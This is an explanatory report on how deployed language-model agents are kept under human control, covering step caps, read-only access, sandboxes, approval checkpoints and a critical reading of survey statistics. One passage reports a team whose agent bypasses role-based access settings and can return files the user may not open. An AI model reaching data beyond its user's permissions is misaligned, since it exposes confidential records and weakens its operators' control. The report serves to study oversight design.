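# How production deployments of language model agents limit autonomy, and why

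## What is a production agent, and how can its autonomy be limited?

A language model agent is a software system in which a large language model uses tools to carry out a task of several steps. The tools are programs that the model can call, such as a database search, a web browser or an email client. Businesses use agents to answer customers, repair software, prepare insurance cases and investigate faults in their computer systems. The typical deployed agent takes only a few steps before a person intervenes. People who build and study agents disagree about why businesses limit autonomy this much.

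Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed people who build such systems in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They define a production system as one that is fully deployed and used by its intended users in live conditions. A pilot is released to a controlled group of real users for evaluation or as part of a phased release. They count both as deployed agents. They define a step as one model call or one use of a tool, though other studies count steps differently.

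The meaning of "agent" is less settled. Pan and colleagues let each respondent decide what counted as an agent. In his blog note *Building effective agents*, the programmer Simon Willison complained that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. He was recommending Anthropic's post of the same title (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024), which does define it. The post divides "agentic systems" into two kinds. In a workflow, developers set the path in code, and the model and its tools follow it. In an agent, in the post's narrow sense, the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools. Because surveys use "agent" for both kinds, this report calls the narrow kind an "open agent loop", in which the model acts, looks at the result, and chooses the next step, repeating until it judges the task done or hits a stopping condition.

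LangChain, a company that sells software for building agents, uses a broader definition. Its post *What is an agent?* defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide the control flow of an application, meaning which part of the program runs next. LangChain acknowledges that this includes a very simple system in which a model reads a request and sends it down one of two paths. Schluntz and Zhang call this design routing and classify it as a workflow. The same product can therefore be an agent to LangChain and a workflow to Anthropic, and a survey's count of agents depends on which definition its respondents used. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage logs, defines an agent more broadly still, as any AI system with tools that let it take actions.

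LangChain's *What is an AI agent?* (Ou, 2026) later divided control flow by who decides the output of each step, who decides which step comes next, and who decides which steps are available. In a workflow, the model decides only the outputs. In an open loop, it also decides the order of the steps, but the developer still chooses the tools. A few research systems also build their own tools. Ou's example is Voyager, an agent that learned skills in Minecraft and reused them in later runs.

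### One task, built twice

Pre-authorisation is an insurer's check, before a treatment, on whether the policy will pay for it. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed has an agent that does this in a fixed order: look up the coverage, review whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identify risks. The model can make some choices within each stage, and in the last one it can decide that a case needs human attention. The aim of each stage and the kind of output it must produce are the same for every case.

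Suppose an insurer receives a request for a knee scan. Code queries the policy database and passes the relevant clause to the model. The model compares the doctor's letter with the insurer's criteria and writes a finding. Another model call checks for anything unusual, such as a second scan within two months. A nurse at the insurer then reads a short summary. The team knew all three stages before the request arrived, and if the summary is wrong, they can check each stage in turn to find the fault.

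Suppose the developers instead build an open loop around the same model. They give the model a goal (work out whether the policy covers this scan, and prepare the case) and tools for searching the policy, reading the patient record, looking up medical guidelines and messaging the clinic. They can't predict how many steps it will take. It may look up the policy, find that the plan excludes the scan, and finish after one call. With the next patient, it may notice that the letter mentions an X-ray nobody attached, message the clinic, read the report when it arrives, and check the guidelines again before preparing the case. The workflow would have sent that case to the nurse without the X-ray report. But the model may also skip the necessity review because the letter sounded convincing, or search the guidelines fourteen times.

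Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability and consistency, and open loops for problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. They warn that loops cost more and that errors can compound across steps. According to Ou, using a loop where a workflow would do adds unnecessary randomness, while a workflow built for a task that needs a loop breaks as soon as the inputs change. Ou usually recommends combining the two. For example, the insurer could keep the three stages in order and let the model loop freely inside the medical review.

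### The separate ways to limit an agent

The insurer can choose the loop and still supervise it. Developers can set at least five kinds of limit, each on a different part of the system.

A fixed workflow sets the order of steps in advance, so the model does not choose what to do next, for the whole task or for part of it.

A cap on steps or model calls limits how long that choice lasts without otherwise restricting it. For example, the system might stop or pass the case to a person after the tenth call. Schluntz and Zhang call such stopping conditions common, and the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed usually set theirs by rule of thumb. Caps also reduce cost and waiting time, so a low cap doesn't necessarily mean that a team distrusts its agent.

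Restricting an agent's tools limits what it can access or change. Six of the 20 interviewed teams give the agent read-only access. Three run it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where mistakes stay contained. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes two finer restrictions. In "tool fencing", the tool checks each call and rejects any that falls outside its bounds, so the limit does not depend on the model following instructions. "Write staging" lets the agent write only a draft, which becomes the official record when someone commits it.

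Human approval means that a person must accept an action or output before it takes effect. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which stops every case at the same point, from escalation, where the agent stops when it is unsure or can't handle the case. For example, an insurer with a checkpoint has a nurse sign every refusal. With escalation, the nurse sees only the cases that the system flags, so the protection depends on how well the system recognizes when it is unsure.

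The last limit is on who can use the agent. Many companies release an agent to employees before they release it to customers. Pan and colleagues heard two reasons for this: mistakes inside the organisation do less harm, and a colleague who can take over is close by.

### Loose here, tight there

These limits can be set independently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, defined by how far the developer intends the agent to operate without its user. It contrasts an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision with one that has many tools but keeps asking its user what to do. The first is more autonomous, even though it can do far less.

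Real software shows the same pattern. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, read the source code of ten applications built on AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and scored each application on five attributes. Two of the ten came out like this:

| Attribute | Composio | GPT-Academic |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | can run arbitrary code | can run arbitrary code |
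| Environment | internet and local machine | internet and local machine |
| Order of interactions | predetermined | unbounded |
| Consulting a person | never | always |
| Monitoring | dashboards or explanations for users | logs |

Composio is more autonomous by the fourth row and GPT-Academic by the third, a difference that an average would hide. The scores should be read with some care. Three raters agreed fairly well on the order of interactions and on human involvement, but poorly on actions, where their agreement was 0.30 on a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cihon and colleagues also read the code without running it, so the scores don't show how people use these applications in practice.

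Some products let users set these controls separately. For its coding agent Codex, OpenAI documents a sandbox mode, which determines what the agent can technically do (where it can write, whether it can reach the network), and an approval policy, which determines when it must ask first. The common approval settings range from asking before any command outside a trusted set, to asking only to leave the sandbox, to never asking. Users can also send eligible approval requests to a reviewer agent instead of a person, which still limits what the coding agent can do without approval.

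A step count alone can therefore mislead. A monitoring agent that takes a hundred read-only steps may be less of a worry than an agent that takes two steps and makes a payment on the second. Safin and Balta argue that designers deliberately trade the limits against each other, and that an agent should be able to do less when people have less chance to correct its errors. Their example of a workable high-autonomy system scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal page, but cannot change any official record. Anthropic's usage study, which had its Claude model score nearly a million tool calls from one to ten, found a similar separation between autonomy and risk. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while fetching patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk.

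What an agent can do differs from what its owners allow it to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) puts the two on separate scales, with capability informing the permitted level of autonomy but not determining it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most evaluations of agent autonomy blur this distinction because they rely on capability benchmarks.

### Approving an action and judging its quality

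Surveys often combine human approval of agents' work with human evaluation of it. Human approval happens while the agent runs, and nothing takes effect without it. In human evaluation, people judge the quality of the agent's outputs, either before release or by sampling afterwards, and the agent may continue regardless of their judgment.

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of the 31 respondents who answered for deployed agents used "human-in-the-loop" evaluation. This does not estimate how many agents need permission to act, because the question was about which methods gave respondents confidence that the system consistently produced good output. The manual options included expert review and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. Under the same heading, Pan and colleagues describe medical professionals who test a healthcare agent during development and engineers who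 decide which of an agent's proposed repairs to carry out, but only the engineers are approving actions. LangChain's *State of AI Agents* (2024), a survey of over 1,300 professionals, also groups human approval with expert checks of responses, tracing (recording an agent's steps) and tool permissions as ways of keeping agents in check.

A single system can include both approval and evaluation. Some interviewed teams have a second language model score each final answer. Answers above a threshold go out automatically, and the rest go to an expert for approval. Experts also evaluate a sample of the answers that passed, for instance 5%. Ou also separates approval from evaluation, but notes that a reviewer's correction during approval can later serve as a test case.

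The difference matters for explaining why limits exist. If a nurse signs every refusal, each refused patient has a named person to complain about. Reviewing a weekly sample of fifty cases does not provide that, even if it gives the insurer a good estimate of its error rate.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

One explanation for limits on agents' autonomy is the need for assurance, meaning evidence that lets an accountable person or organisation justify relying on a system. If an insurer wrongly refuses a treatment, someone must answer to the patient, and perhaps to a regulator or a court. A better model makes such refusals rarer, but someone must still answer for them. If the need for assurance explains the limits, they should be tighter where errors are more serious or where rules reserve a decision for people, and they should stay tight when better models arrive. If a regulated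 firm stopped requiring a nurse's signature soon after a model upgrade, with the rules and the stakes unchanged, that would be evidence against this explanation.

The immature-models explanation is simpler. Companies limit agents because models are not yet reliable, meaning that they don't behave correctly run after run and across varied inputs, which is harder than doing a task well once. If this is right, the limits should loosen as reliability rises, on the same task and in the same organisation. Safin and Balta describe a public body that used an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right office. The design at first required an expert to confirm each dispatch, but as the classifier grew more accurate, the designers dropped that checkpoint and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. This is a weak test of the explanation, because a person at the receiving office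 would notice a misdirected email.

The remaining explanation is that teams lack tools for checking a model's work. A model may be good enough, but without a practical way to show it, teams rely on people to check. Coding agents have compilers and test suites that catch many errors within minutes. For agents used in insurance, Pan and colleagues found that the true signals of correctness come from financial losses or delayed patient approvals, which arrive late and are hard to use in an automatic check. If missing tools are the cause, we would expect the same model to get looser limits wherever checking is easy and automatic.

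Comparing coding with insurance will not separate these accounts, because a coding error that a test catches also does little harm, so both the assurance and tooling accounts imply that coding agents will have more autonomy. It would be more informative to compare tasks where errors are harmful but easy to check for with tasks where they are harmless but hard to check for. An error in a tax calculation can bring penalties, but software can check much of the calculation against the rules. Bad advertising copy does little harm, but software cannot test whether copy is good. More autonomy for agents on the tax work would favour the tooling account, while more autonomy on the copy would favour assurance. Reliability and tooling are harder to separate, because a team that builds a better test may discover that its model was already reliable and loosen the limits without changing the model.

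## How many steps do production agents take before a person steps in?

The most direct evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who report that 68% of the deployed agents in their survey run for at most ten steps before a person has to step in. Only 60 people answered that question, and they may not all have understood it the same way. The study's interviews cover just 20 systems, but they are more detailed and reveal limits that a step count would miss.

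### Twenty interviews and 306 responses

Pan and colleagues gathered their data between April and November 2025. For the interviews, they looked for technical experts who were willing to add to public case studies. The interviewers worked from a list of eleven topics and gave priority to the first five: the problem the system solves, how the team judges success, how the team built the system, what stage it had reached, and what its users and stakeholders demand. They left cost and user numbers for when there was time. One prompt, on how the team built the system, covered the ratio of automation to human interaction and whether the team had that ratio "by design or limitation". So at least some teams had the chance to explain their limits in their own words.

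The survey covered more people in less depth. The researchers wrote 47 questions, nearly all optional, for people who build agents, and received 306 valid responses. Each response describes one system. Respondents who worked on several had to pick either the one they knew best or the one closest to production with the most users, but they could submit more responses about the others.

The main results use only the 86 responses, out of 306, that concern systems in active production or in a pilot. The other 220 include responses about prototypes, research projects and retired systems. Respondents could stop after a core set of questions or continue to an additional set. Sixty of the 86 answered the question about steps, which was in the core set, and 31 answered the question about how teams evaluate their agents, which was in the additional set.

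The 68% is based on a sample of 60, but two listings of the December 2025 study at the International Conference on Machine Learning give larger numbers that are easy to mistake for that sample size. The abstract in the programme for *Oral 6B Agentic Systems*, which lists a talk on the study for 9 July 2026, gives 86 practitioners with deployed systems. The other listing, titled *Characterizing Agents in Production*, gives 306 practitioners just before the 68%. Both numbers correctly describe the survey at some stage of filtering.

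### The distribution

Respondents chose from a list of ranges. Pan and colleagues publish the results as percentages, so the counts below are calculated from those percentages and the total of 60. The row for hundreds or more is the remainder after subtracting the other answers.

| Steps or cycles before user input | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | 28 | 46.7% |
| Five to ten | 13 | 21.7% |
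| Tens | 10 | 16.7% |
| Hundreds or more, but with some limit | 5 | 8.3% |
| No limit | 4 | 6.7% |

Forty-one of the 60 systems stop for human input within ten steps, and the median system falls just inside the range of five to ten. Nine systems can run for hundreds of steps or indefinitely. Long autonomous runs were already happening in 2025, but they were unusual among deployed agents.

If the 60 answers were a random draw from all deployed agents, the 95% margin of error for a share *p* would be about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/60). For the 68%, this is 12 points, so the true share could be anywhere from roughly 56% to 80%. The range is about 34% to 59% for agents that stop within four steps, and about 3% to 16% for agents with no limit, a category with four answers. The data still support the claim that most deployed agents run briefly, but the claim that about half stop within four steps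 is much less certain, since the data would also fit a share of one third.

Twenty-six of the 86 people with deployed agents skipped the question. The share whose agents run for at most ten steps would drop to 48% if all of those 26 had agents that ran for longer, and rise to 78% if none did. Neither extreme is likely, but the people who skipped may well differ from those who answered, because the question is easier for someone whose agent takes three steps than for someone whose agent takes anywhere from five to several hundred.

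### What people were answering

All of this takes the answers at face value. The question was "how many steps or cycles can execute autonomously until user input is required", and almost every term in it is ambiguous.

In the step question, "user" means whoever or whatever directly uses the system. Respondents had identified this user a few questions earlier, choosing from employees, outside customers, other AI agents and ordinary software. An agent that works for a billing program, and stops when it needs something from that program, would therefore count as stopping for its user. Pan and colleagues go a little beyond what they asked when they describe the result as steps before *human* intervention. The difference probably affects the figure only slightly, because the vast majority of systems in the survey serve people.

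The difference between needing user input and having a person intervene is a more serious problem. An assistant answering an employee's question about parental leave might search the staff handbook, read a page, write a reply, and then wait for the next question. It needs user input after three steps, but nobody has intervened. Another agent might spend three steps diagnosing a fault and then wait for an engineer to approve restarting a server. Both fall in the lowest range of step counts, but only the second waits for permission. The survey has a separate question on the user's role, with choices such as operator (who starts tasks, guides them and decides when they are finished) and approver (who accepts or rejects a solution). Splitting the step counts by role would show how many of the short runs end in an approval.

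To take part, respondents had to work on something they would call an "AI agent", "agentic" or an "assistant". Chatbots with a search tool can qualify as assistants, and they will tend to take few steps however much their developers trust them.

The question also doesn't define "step". The paper defines it as one model call or one use of a tool, but respondents saw only "steps or cycles". In an agent loop, one cycle contains at least a model call and a tool call, so a developer whose agent goes round the loop four times could reasonably tick "four or fewer", while the paper's definition would give eight steps or more. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, a help text explains inference-time scaling, which replaces a single model call with many, and includes calling models repeatedly to choose a single next step. In that usage, one step can involve dozens of model calls. About 31% of the deployed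 agents use such techniques, so this affects real answers. The paper also mixes the units in one summary sentence, which gives the 68% in steps and the 46.7% in model calls.

Most of these ambiguities make runs look shorter than they would under a strict count of model and tool calls, or make ordinary pauses in a conversation look like supervision. The share of deployed agents that people stop within ten strictly counted steps is therefore probably below 68%, but the survey doesn't provide enough information to estimate by how much.

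### Short task or short leash?

Even an exact count of four steps would not show that anyone had limited the agent, because some tasks need only a few steps. An agent with complete freedom would still take only about two steps to check whether a parcel has shipped.

Pan and colleagues evidently saw this difficulty, because they next asked what determines the number. Respondents could choose problem complexity, non-determinism in the agent's planning (the model does not take the same route every time), or preset limits such as a configuration setting, or say that they did not know. Only "preset limits" clearly describes a restriction. "Problem complexity" suggests that the agent stops when the work is done. "Non-determinism" might mean either that the count varies from run to run or that the team restricts the agent because it is unpredictable.

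The split between these answers would help a great deal, but the paper does not give it alongside the step counts. Based on the interviews, it reports that teams limit steps on purpose because of problem complexity, unpredictable planning and latency (the time a user waits for a result). The interviews are decent evidence that deliberate limits exist, but they don't show how many of the 41 short-running systems in the survey have one. The paper presents the 68% as a sign that teams deliberately constrain autonomy, but its evidence that the constraint is deliberate comes from the interviews.

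The list of answers also omits latency, cost, and any requirement from a regulator, contract or company rule that a person sign off at that point. A respondent with such a requirement would presumably have ticked "preset limits", which shows that a limit exists but not why. So even a full breakdown would not have separated assurance from the other explanations.

Interviewed teams commonly cap steps or model calls to keep response times down. One team also built a database of request types and the tool calls that handle each one. When a new request resembles a stored type, the system runs the stored calls, so the model does not have to work out which calls to make. This cut response times by orders of magnitude, and presumably cut the model's steps as well.

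In the survey, only four of 27 respondents said they had to fix latency before deployment or made it their top priority afterwards, and sixteen called it marginal. These answers are weak evidence that latency has little effect on step limits, because a team that has already capped its agent at six steps to keep it fast will report that speed is not much of a problem. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams run agents asynchronously, with nobody waiting for the answer, which is better evidence that speed is a minor reason for most teams to limit steps. Voice and live chat agents are exceptions, because a pause of a few seconds spoils the conversation.

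### Prototypes run longer

Pan and colleagues also publish the step distribution for systems at every stage of development, based on answers from 89 people. Prototypes, research projects and retired systems fall under "tens" and "no limit" more often than production systems do, which shifts the distribution toward longer runs. The researchers conclude that teams explore freely at first, then tighten the limits as they approach production to control cost, delay and cascading failures.

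Teams may lower the limit when they deploy an agent, but the evidence for this is thin. Of the 89 answers, 60 come from deployed systems, so the apparent shift depends on the other 29. The survey also recorded each system only once, so it did not observe any team lowering a limit. The same pattern would appear if short, routine jobs reached production while long, ambitious projects stayed in the laboratory. It would also appear if prototype builders had not yet set a limit, which they don't need to do while they are the only users.

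The published comparison groups retired systems with prototypes and research projects, so it can't show whether the agents that companies abandoned were mostly the long-running ones. If they were, that would be a sign that autonomy itself causes trouble in production.

Still, the direction of the difference matches other contrasts in the data. Experimental systems combine more models and are more likely to use techniques that call models repeatedly (44%, against 31% of deployed systems). They also rely more on automated checks and somewhat less on people. One would expect deployed systems to be simpler in these ways if teams favoured control, or if more controlled projects were more likely to be deployed.

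### Sixteen of twenty follow a set path

How long an agent runs is a separate question from who chooses its steps. None of the 47 survey questions covers who chooses, so the evidence on this comes entirely from the interviews. Sixteen of the 20 teams use what Pan and colleagues call structured workflows, in which developers set the sequence of tasks beforehand and the agent works within a well-defined set of actions. Only one team lets its agent explore without such constraints.

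The insurance agent that handles pre-authorisations is one of the sixteen. The model has some freedom inside each of the agent's three fixed stages, so the agent mixes a workflow with something looser, and others probably do too. Nine of the 20 cases use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and the model answers from them. These range from a single agent that searches by calling a tool to pipelines with more than 20 subtasks, where developers have configured the retrieval at each point. One team describes its agents as its own version of ReAct, a well-known design for an open agent loop.

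So "structured" is a broad category, which the study contrasts with agents that explore freely and set their own objectives. An agent that chooses its own searches in pursuit of a fixed goal still counts as structured, but under Anthropic's definition it would be an open loop. The share of workflows in the strict sense is therefore probably below 80%, even within these 20 teams.

A fixed path can also be long. A pipeline of more than 20 subtasks takes more than 20 steps if it runs from start to finish, even though the model may have chosen none of them. The study's two best-known results, that 68% of agents are short-running and 80% follow a fixed path, come from different groups of systems, so they don't show how many agents are both. Nobody has published how many steps the sixteen fixed workflows take or how many of the 41 short-running agents follow a fixed sequence.

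The two groups also build their agents differently. Three of the 20 interviewed teams use an outside framework such as LangChain's, compared with 61% of survey respondents with deployed agents. Teams that write their own software may well make other choices differently too, so the interview results may not apply to the survey respondents.

Most interviewees said they lay out the path in advance because they want control and a human expert involved, so that the system is reliable. Pan and colleagues add another reason: teams usually start from an existing business process. An insurer's staff, for example, presumably checked coverage before medical necessity long before they used language models, and the agent follows the same order. In that case, the fixed sequence reflects how people did the job and is weak evidence of how far anyone trusts the model. The team might keep the sequence even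 if the model were perfect.

Some teams were already loosening their designs. Four use a planning agent that breaks a request into parts and sends each part to a specialised agent. Another divides its agents into generators and verifiers, and can give the generators more freedom because software checks their work. Several more said they were experimenting with letting the model decide what to do next. It is unclear how many of these teams are among the sixteen, and they may account for the three systems that are neither structured nor wholly free.

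### What the agent can touch

Two kinds of agent from the interviews show how a team can allow a good deal of freedom inside a tight boundary.

Some site reliability engineers, who keep a company's computer systems running, now use an agent to diagnose incidents. The agent examines different layers of the system, identifies a likely cause, and writes a bug report with a proposed plan of action. An engineer then decides what to carry out. The agent has read-only access, so it cannot restart a server or change a setting.

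Code migration, the job of moving software to a new version or platform, needs an agent that can modify code. The migration agent in the study makes and tests its changes in a sandbox that mirrors the real environment, and the changes reach the real code only after software has verified them. The one agent in the study that explores without constraints also runs only in a sandbox, and an automated pipeline builds and tests its final output before it goes any further.

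These are examples of the two most common restrictions that teams reported, read-only access (six teams) and sandboxes (three). Pan and colleagues describe two more, each used by one team. One team put a layer of wrapper interfaces between its agent and the production systems. Without wrappers, an agent that needs to know how often a service is failing might get direct access to the monitoring system and write its own queries. With them, it gets a single function that returns the failure rate. It can't see how the function works or misuse commands that the wrapper doesn't expose.

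Another team tries to give its agent the same permissions as the person using it, an approach known as role-based access control. An agent that helps a junior clerk should see only the files that the clerk may open. The team finds this hard to get right because its agent can bypass the settings when it reaches tools or documents whose detailed permissions conflict. For example, a search tool with broad access might return a passage from a file that the clerk could not open directly.

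These counts overlap, so they can't be added together to conclude that eleven of 20 teams restrict access. The incident-diagnosis team that uses wrapper interfaces is also one of the read-only teams, and some teams combine read-only access with a sandbox. The counts are also minimums, because the interviewers' list covered permissions only under constraints and requirements, not as a separate topic. A team that never mentioned its agent's access would not be counted, however strict its limits were.

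Teams also restrict agents by telling them what to do and giving them few tools. In the survey, 52% of deployed agents have instructions shorter than 500 tokens (fragments of words), or about a page of text, while a few have instructions longer than 10,000. According to the interviews, these long instructions usually belong to agents that deal with outside clients, because developers have to include many guardrails.

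Agents that serve customers face the tightest limits. They typically retrieve information at a set point and only from particular documents, whereas an internal agent might decide for itself whether and where to search. They also follow a fixed sequence of actions, and a person has to approve the critical ones. Teams cited customers' trust and the money at stake as the reasons. In the survey, 52% of deployed agents serve the organisation's own employees.

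An agent with read-only access can't alter a patient's record, but it can still show the record to the wrong person. Of 29 respondents with deployed agents, 69% said their system retrieves confidential or sensitive information. The privacy measures that teams described were mainly legal, such as contracts that stop the model's provider from training on the data. These measures don't limit what the agent puts in its answers.

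Respondents ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest challenge, and Pan and colleagues think restrictions like these let teams put imperfect agents into production. On their account, the team only has to check that the final result is good enough, rather than ensure that each action is correct. If they are right, agents in sandboxes or with read-only access should have the longest runs, because a mistake wastes little more than computing time. The survey doesn't test this, because none of its questions cover whether an agent can change anything.

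### Whose agents are these?

Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through their own networks. Their reference list includes a summit on agentic AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and a San Francisco meetup called "Agents in Production", both held in August 2025. Some respondents may have come from these events, which attract people who already build agents and like to discuss them. The search for interviewees began with published case studies, which favours companies willing to publicise their work. The margin of error calculated above assumes a random sample, so it understates the real uncertainty.

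The researchers reply that they set out to document the leading edge. This is a reasonable aim, and it answers the complaint that their sample does not look like the average business. But it also means the 68% applies only to leading-edge deployments. A reader who wants to know about all the agents now running in companies has to guess how the leading edge differs from the rest.

The true share of production agents that run for at most ten steps before a person steps in may be higher than 68%. If the teams with the most expertise stop their agents within ten steps, an ordinary company with less expertise is unlikely to allow more. But the share could also be lower. Experienced teams know how agents fail, while a small company that has just bought an agent may leave it running because nobody thought to set a limit. The data also misses secretive companies, which could allow more steps or fewer.

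The 68% is also a share of systems, not of use, so an agent with ten users counts as much as one with a million. Pan and colleagues asked how many people use each production system daily, but did not weight the step shares by the answers. If a few popular products run for hundreds of steps, most of the work could be happening in long runs even though most agents take short ones. The reverse is also possible. Respondents could submit more than one response, and two colleagues could have unknowingly described the same system, so the 60 answers may not represent 60 unrelated agents.

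The paper's count of 26 domains gives some reassurance about breadth, though perhaps less than it seems to. Respondents typed in keywords for the areas where their systems operate. OpenAI's GPT-4o then merged similar keywords into categories, which the researchers reviewed. One system could fall into several categories. The count shows that the sample is spread out, but not that any single industry has enough agents to support a conclusion. Dividing 60 step counts among 26 domains would leave two or three in each.

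The lay summary for the conference goes furthest beyond the data. It contrasts the many agents that fail with the successful ones and presents "the best agents are deliberately simple" as a discovery. Showing that would have required a comparable group of failed agents, or some measure on which simple agents did better than complex ones. The 86 systems have only one achievement in common, reaching production or a pilot, and some of them are long-running agents.

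The study's age also matters. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams relied on proprietary frontier models, which at the time included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. All are now more than a year old, and much stronger models have replaced them. But deployed systems don't always keep up with new releases. Teams told the interviewers that they tune prompts and tests to a particular model's behavior, so a newer one can break a working agent. At least one team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. Some of the step counts from 2025 may therefore reflect models that were already out of date when the respondents answered.

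The questionnaire asked for contact details so that the researchers could learn more about respondents' systems. The researchers could ask the respondents who gave them to answer the step question again about the same agent, to find out whether the counts have risen since.

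## Do other surveys find the same caution?

The large industry surveys of 2024 to 2026 did not count steps, so they can't directly confirm or contradict the 68%. Their publishers asked what agents may do without permission, who checks the agents' decisions, and whether a company has agents in production. On permissions and checking, respondents describe much the same caution as the practitioners in the study by Pan and colleagues. The percentages are less reliable than they look, because many are executives' estimates of things their companies had probably never measured.

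### Permission to write and delete

LangChain's 2024 survey came closest to asking directly about limits on agents' autonomy. More than 1,300 professionals took part, and 51% had agents in production. LangChain reports that very few respondents let an agent read, write and delete freely. Most gave agents read-only tools or required a person to approve significant actions such as writing or deleting. Firms with more than 2,000 employees relied most on read-only access.

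LangChain published no percentages for these answers, so "very few" could mean 2% or 10%. "Most" also combines two different limits, read-only access and required approval, so LangChain's summary would not change if a company gave its agent more freedom by moving from the first to the second.

Read-only access may also reflect the task more than a lack of trust. The most common use of agents in the survey was research and summarisation, at 58%, and an agent that summarises documents does not need permission to delete them. LangChain thinks large firms choose read-only access to avoid unnecessary risk, which is plausible, but it did not compare large and small firms using agents for the same task. Only about 27% of respondents, or some 350 people, worked at these large firms, and half worked at companies with fewer than 100 people.

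Among respondents with controls on agents in production, 51% of those in technology companies used at least two kinds of control, compared with 39% elsewhere. This difference doesn't settle whether technology companies are more careful, because they could equally be letting their agents do more and need more controls to manage that.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, from a year later, is based on 1,340 responses to a public survey that ran from 18 November to 2 December 2025. Its published write-up gives no figures on tool permissions, so it doesn't show whether teams had loosened them. No later edition seems to have appeared by December 2026, and articles from 2026 that cite LangChain's figure of 57% in production are citing this survey.

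The share of respondents with agents in production rose from 51% in 2024 to 57.3% in 2025. Part of the rise comes from a change in who answered. Companies with 100 to 2,000 employees made up 22% of the 2024 sample and 33% of the 2025 sample, and in 2024 they were the most likely to have agents in production, at 63%. If they had made up 33% of the 2024 sample, that year's overall rate would have been about 53%. The remaining four points may be real growth or may reflect other differences between the two groups of volunteers.

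Respondents again named quality as the biggest barrier to production, at 32%, ahead of latency at 20%. At firms with more than 2,000 employees, security came second at 24.9%, which fits those firms' preference for read-only access a year earlier. But LangChain asked about barriers to production, so the answers don't distinguish teams that withhold an agent because of quality concerns from teams that release one with tight limits.

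### Can an executive know who checked what?

Surveys of managers give more precise figures on supervision. Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) covers 919 senior leaders involved in or responsible for agentic AI at firms with revenue of at least $100 million. Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, had a research firm survey them in November and December 2025. Of these leaders, 13% said they were building only autonomous agents, 23% only agents that people supervise, and 64% both. The survey's most widely quoted figure is that people verify 69% of agents' decisions.

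To calculate that number, a company would have to count every decision its agents made and every decision that someone checked. Nearly three-quarters of the leaders had between two and ten agent projects under way, and about a quarter had more. An agent that answers customers might look up an order, decide that the refund policy applies, and write a reply, which could count as one decision or three. A supervisor who reads fifty of its replies every Friday checks them only after the customers have received them. Only 27% of the leaders listed comprehensive logs among their ways of validating agents, so most of them probably answered from a general impression. A vice president's impression probably reflects the company's rules and doesn't account for reviewers who click "approve" without reading.

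If the 69% is an average of the leaders' estimates, it could also differ greatly from the share of all decisions that people check. Suppose one firm's agents make 100 decisions a week and people check all of them, while another's make a million and people check 5%. The average of the two firms' rates is 52.5%, but people checked only about 5% of all the decisions.

Dynatrace also describes the number in two ways. Its headline presents 69% as a share of decisions, while the text beneath has people validating decisions "for more than two-thirds of respondents". The second reading would be easier to believe, because a leader could know whether people validate decisions at all. Neither reading fits well with another answer in the same survey, in which only 47% of the leaders listed human review of agents' outputs among their validation measures. If the others had no human review, the average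 share of decisions that people verify could not exceed 47%. Some leaders may have had other manual checks in mind, such as reviewing messages between agents by hand, which 44% do. The published report does not include the question, so there is no way to tell.

The press release, Dynatrace (2026), contains further errors. It says organisations "use" or "deploy" autonomous and supervised agents, whereas the report says they are building them. Its regional counts add up to 948 people, while the report's country counts add up to 919. These errors are small, but the first turns the 13% into a claim about agents in use, when the leaders were describing agents still being built.

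A question that offers descriptions to choose from is easier to answer honestly than one that needs a percentage. ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026) gives the answers of 740 senior executives at firms with revenue of $1 billion or more, and shows how they validate what agents produce:

| How the company validates agents' outputs | Share |
|---|---|
| A person reviews outputs | 36% |
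| Monitoring dashboards | 19% |
| A person is involved at every step | 17% |
| Spot checks | 16% |
| A language model scores outputs | 10% |
| No formal process | 2% |

ChapsVision adds up the top four rows and concludes that 88% of approaches involve human review. But watching a dashboard isn't approval, and spot checks are human evaluation. Only the 17% is clearly human approval. The 36% could be approval or evaluation, depending on whether the review happens before an output takes effect. So between 17% and 53% of these companies rely mainly on approval. That range is wide, but it is probably a better guide than the 69%.

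Surveys disagree most about full autonomy. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) asked 360 managers of business software about agents that need no human oversight, and only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying any. Among the leaders Dynatrace surveyed, 77% were building at least some autonomous agents. The six months between the surveys are too short for progress to explain the gap. Gartner surveyed managers whether or not their firms had agents, while Dynatrace chose people already responsible for them. Gartner also specified that the agents needed no oversight. Without that wording, a leader might well call an agent autonomous if it compiles a report overnight for someone to read in the morning.

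The leaders Dynatrace surveyed most often chose, at 45%, a limited ability to set clear rules for when an agent may act alone and when it needs approval as a technical barrier. Companies without such rules would find it hard to say what share of decisions people verify.

### From 57% in production to 2%

Reported figures vary even more on the simplest question, whether a company has agents in production. In *DEMM-Bench*, a benchmark for the records that agents leave behind, Solozobov (2026) lists figures of 57.3%, 24%, 11%, 5% and 2%, and attributes the range to different thresholds for what counts as production. The figures also describe different technologies and different groups of people.

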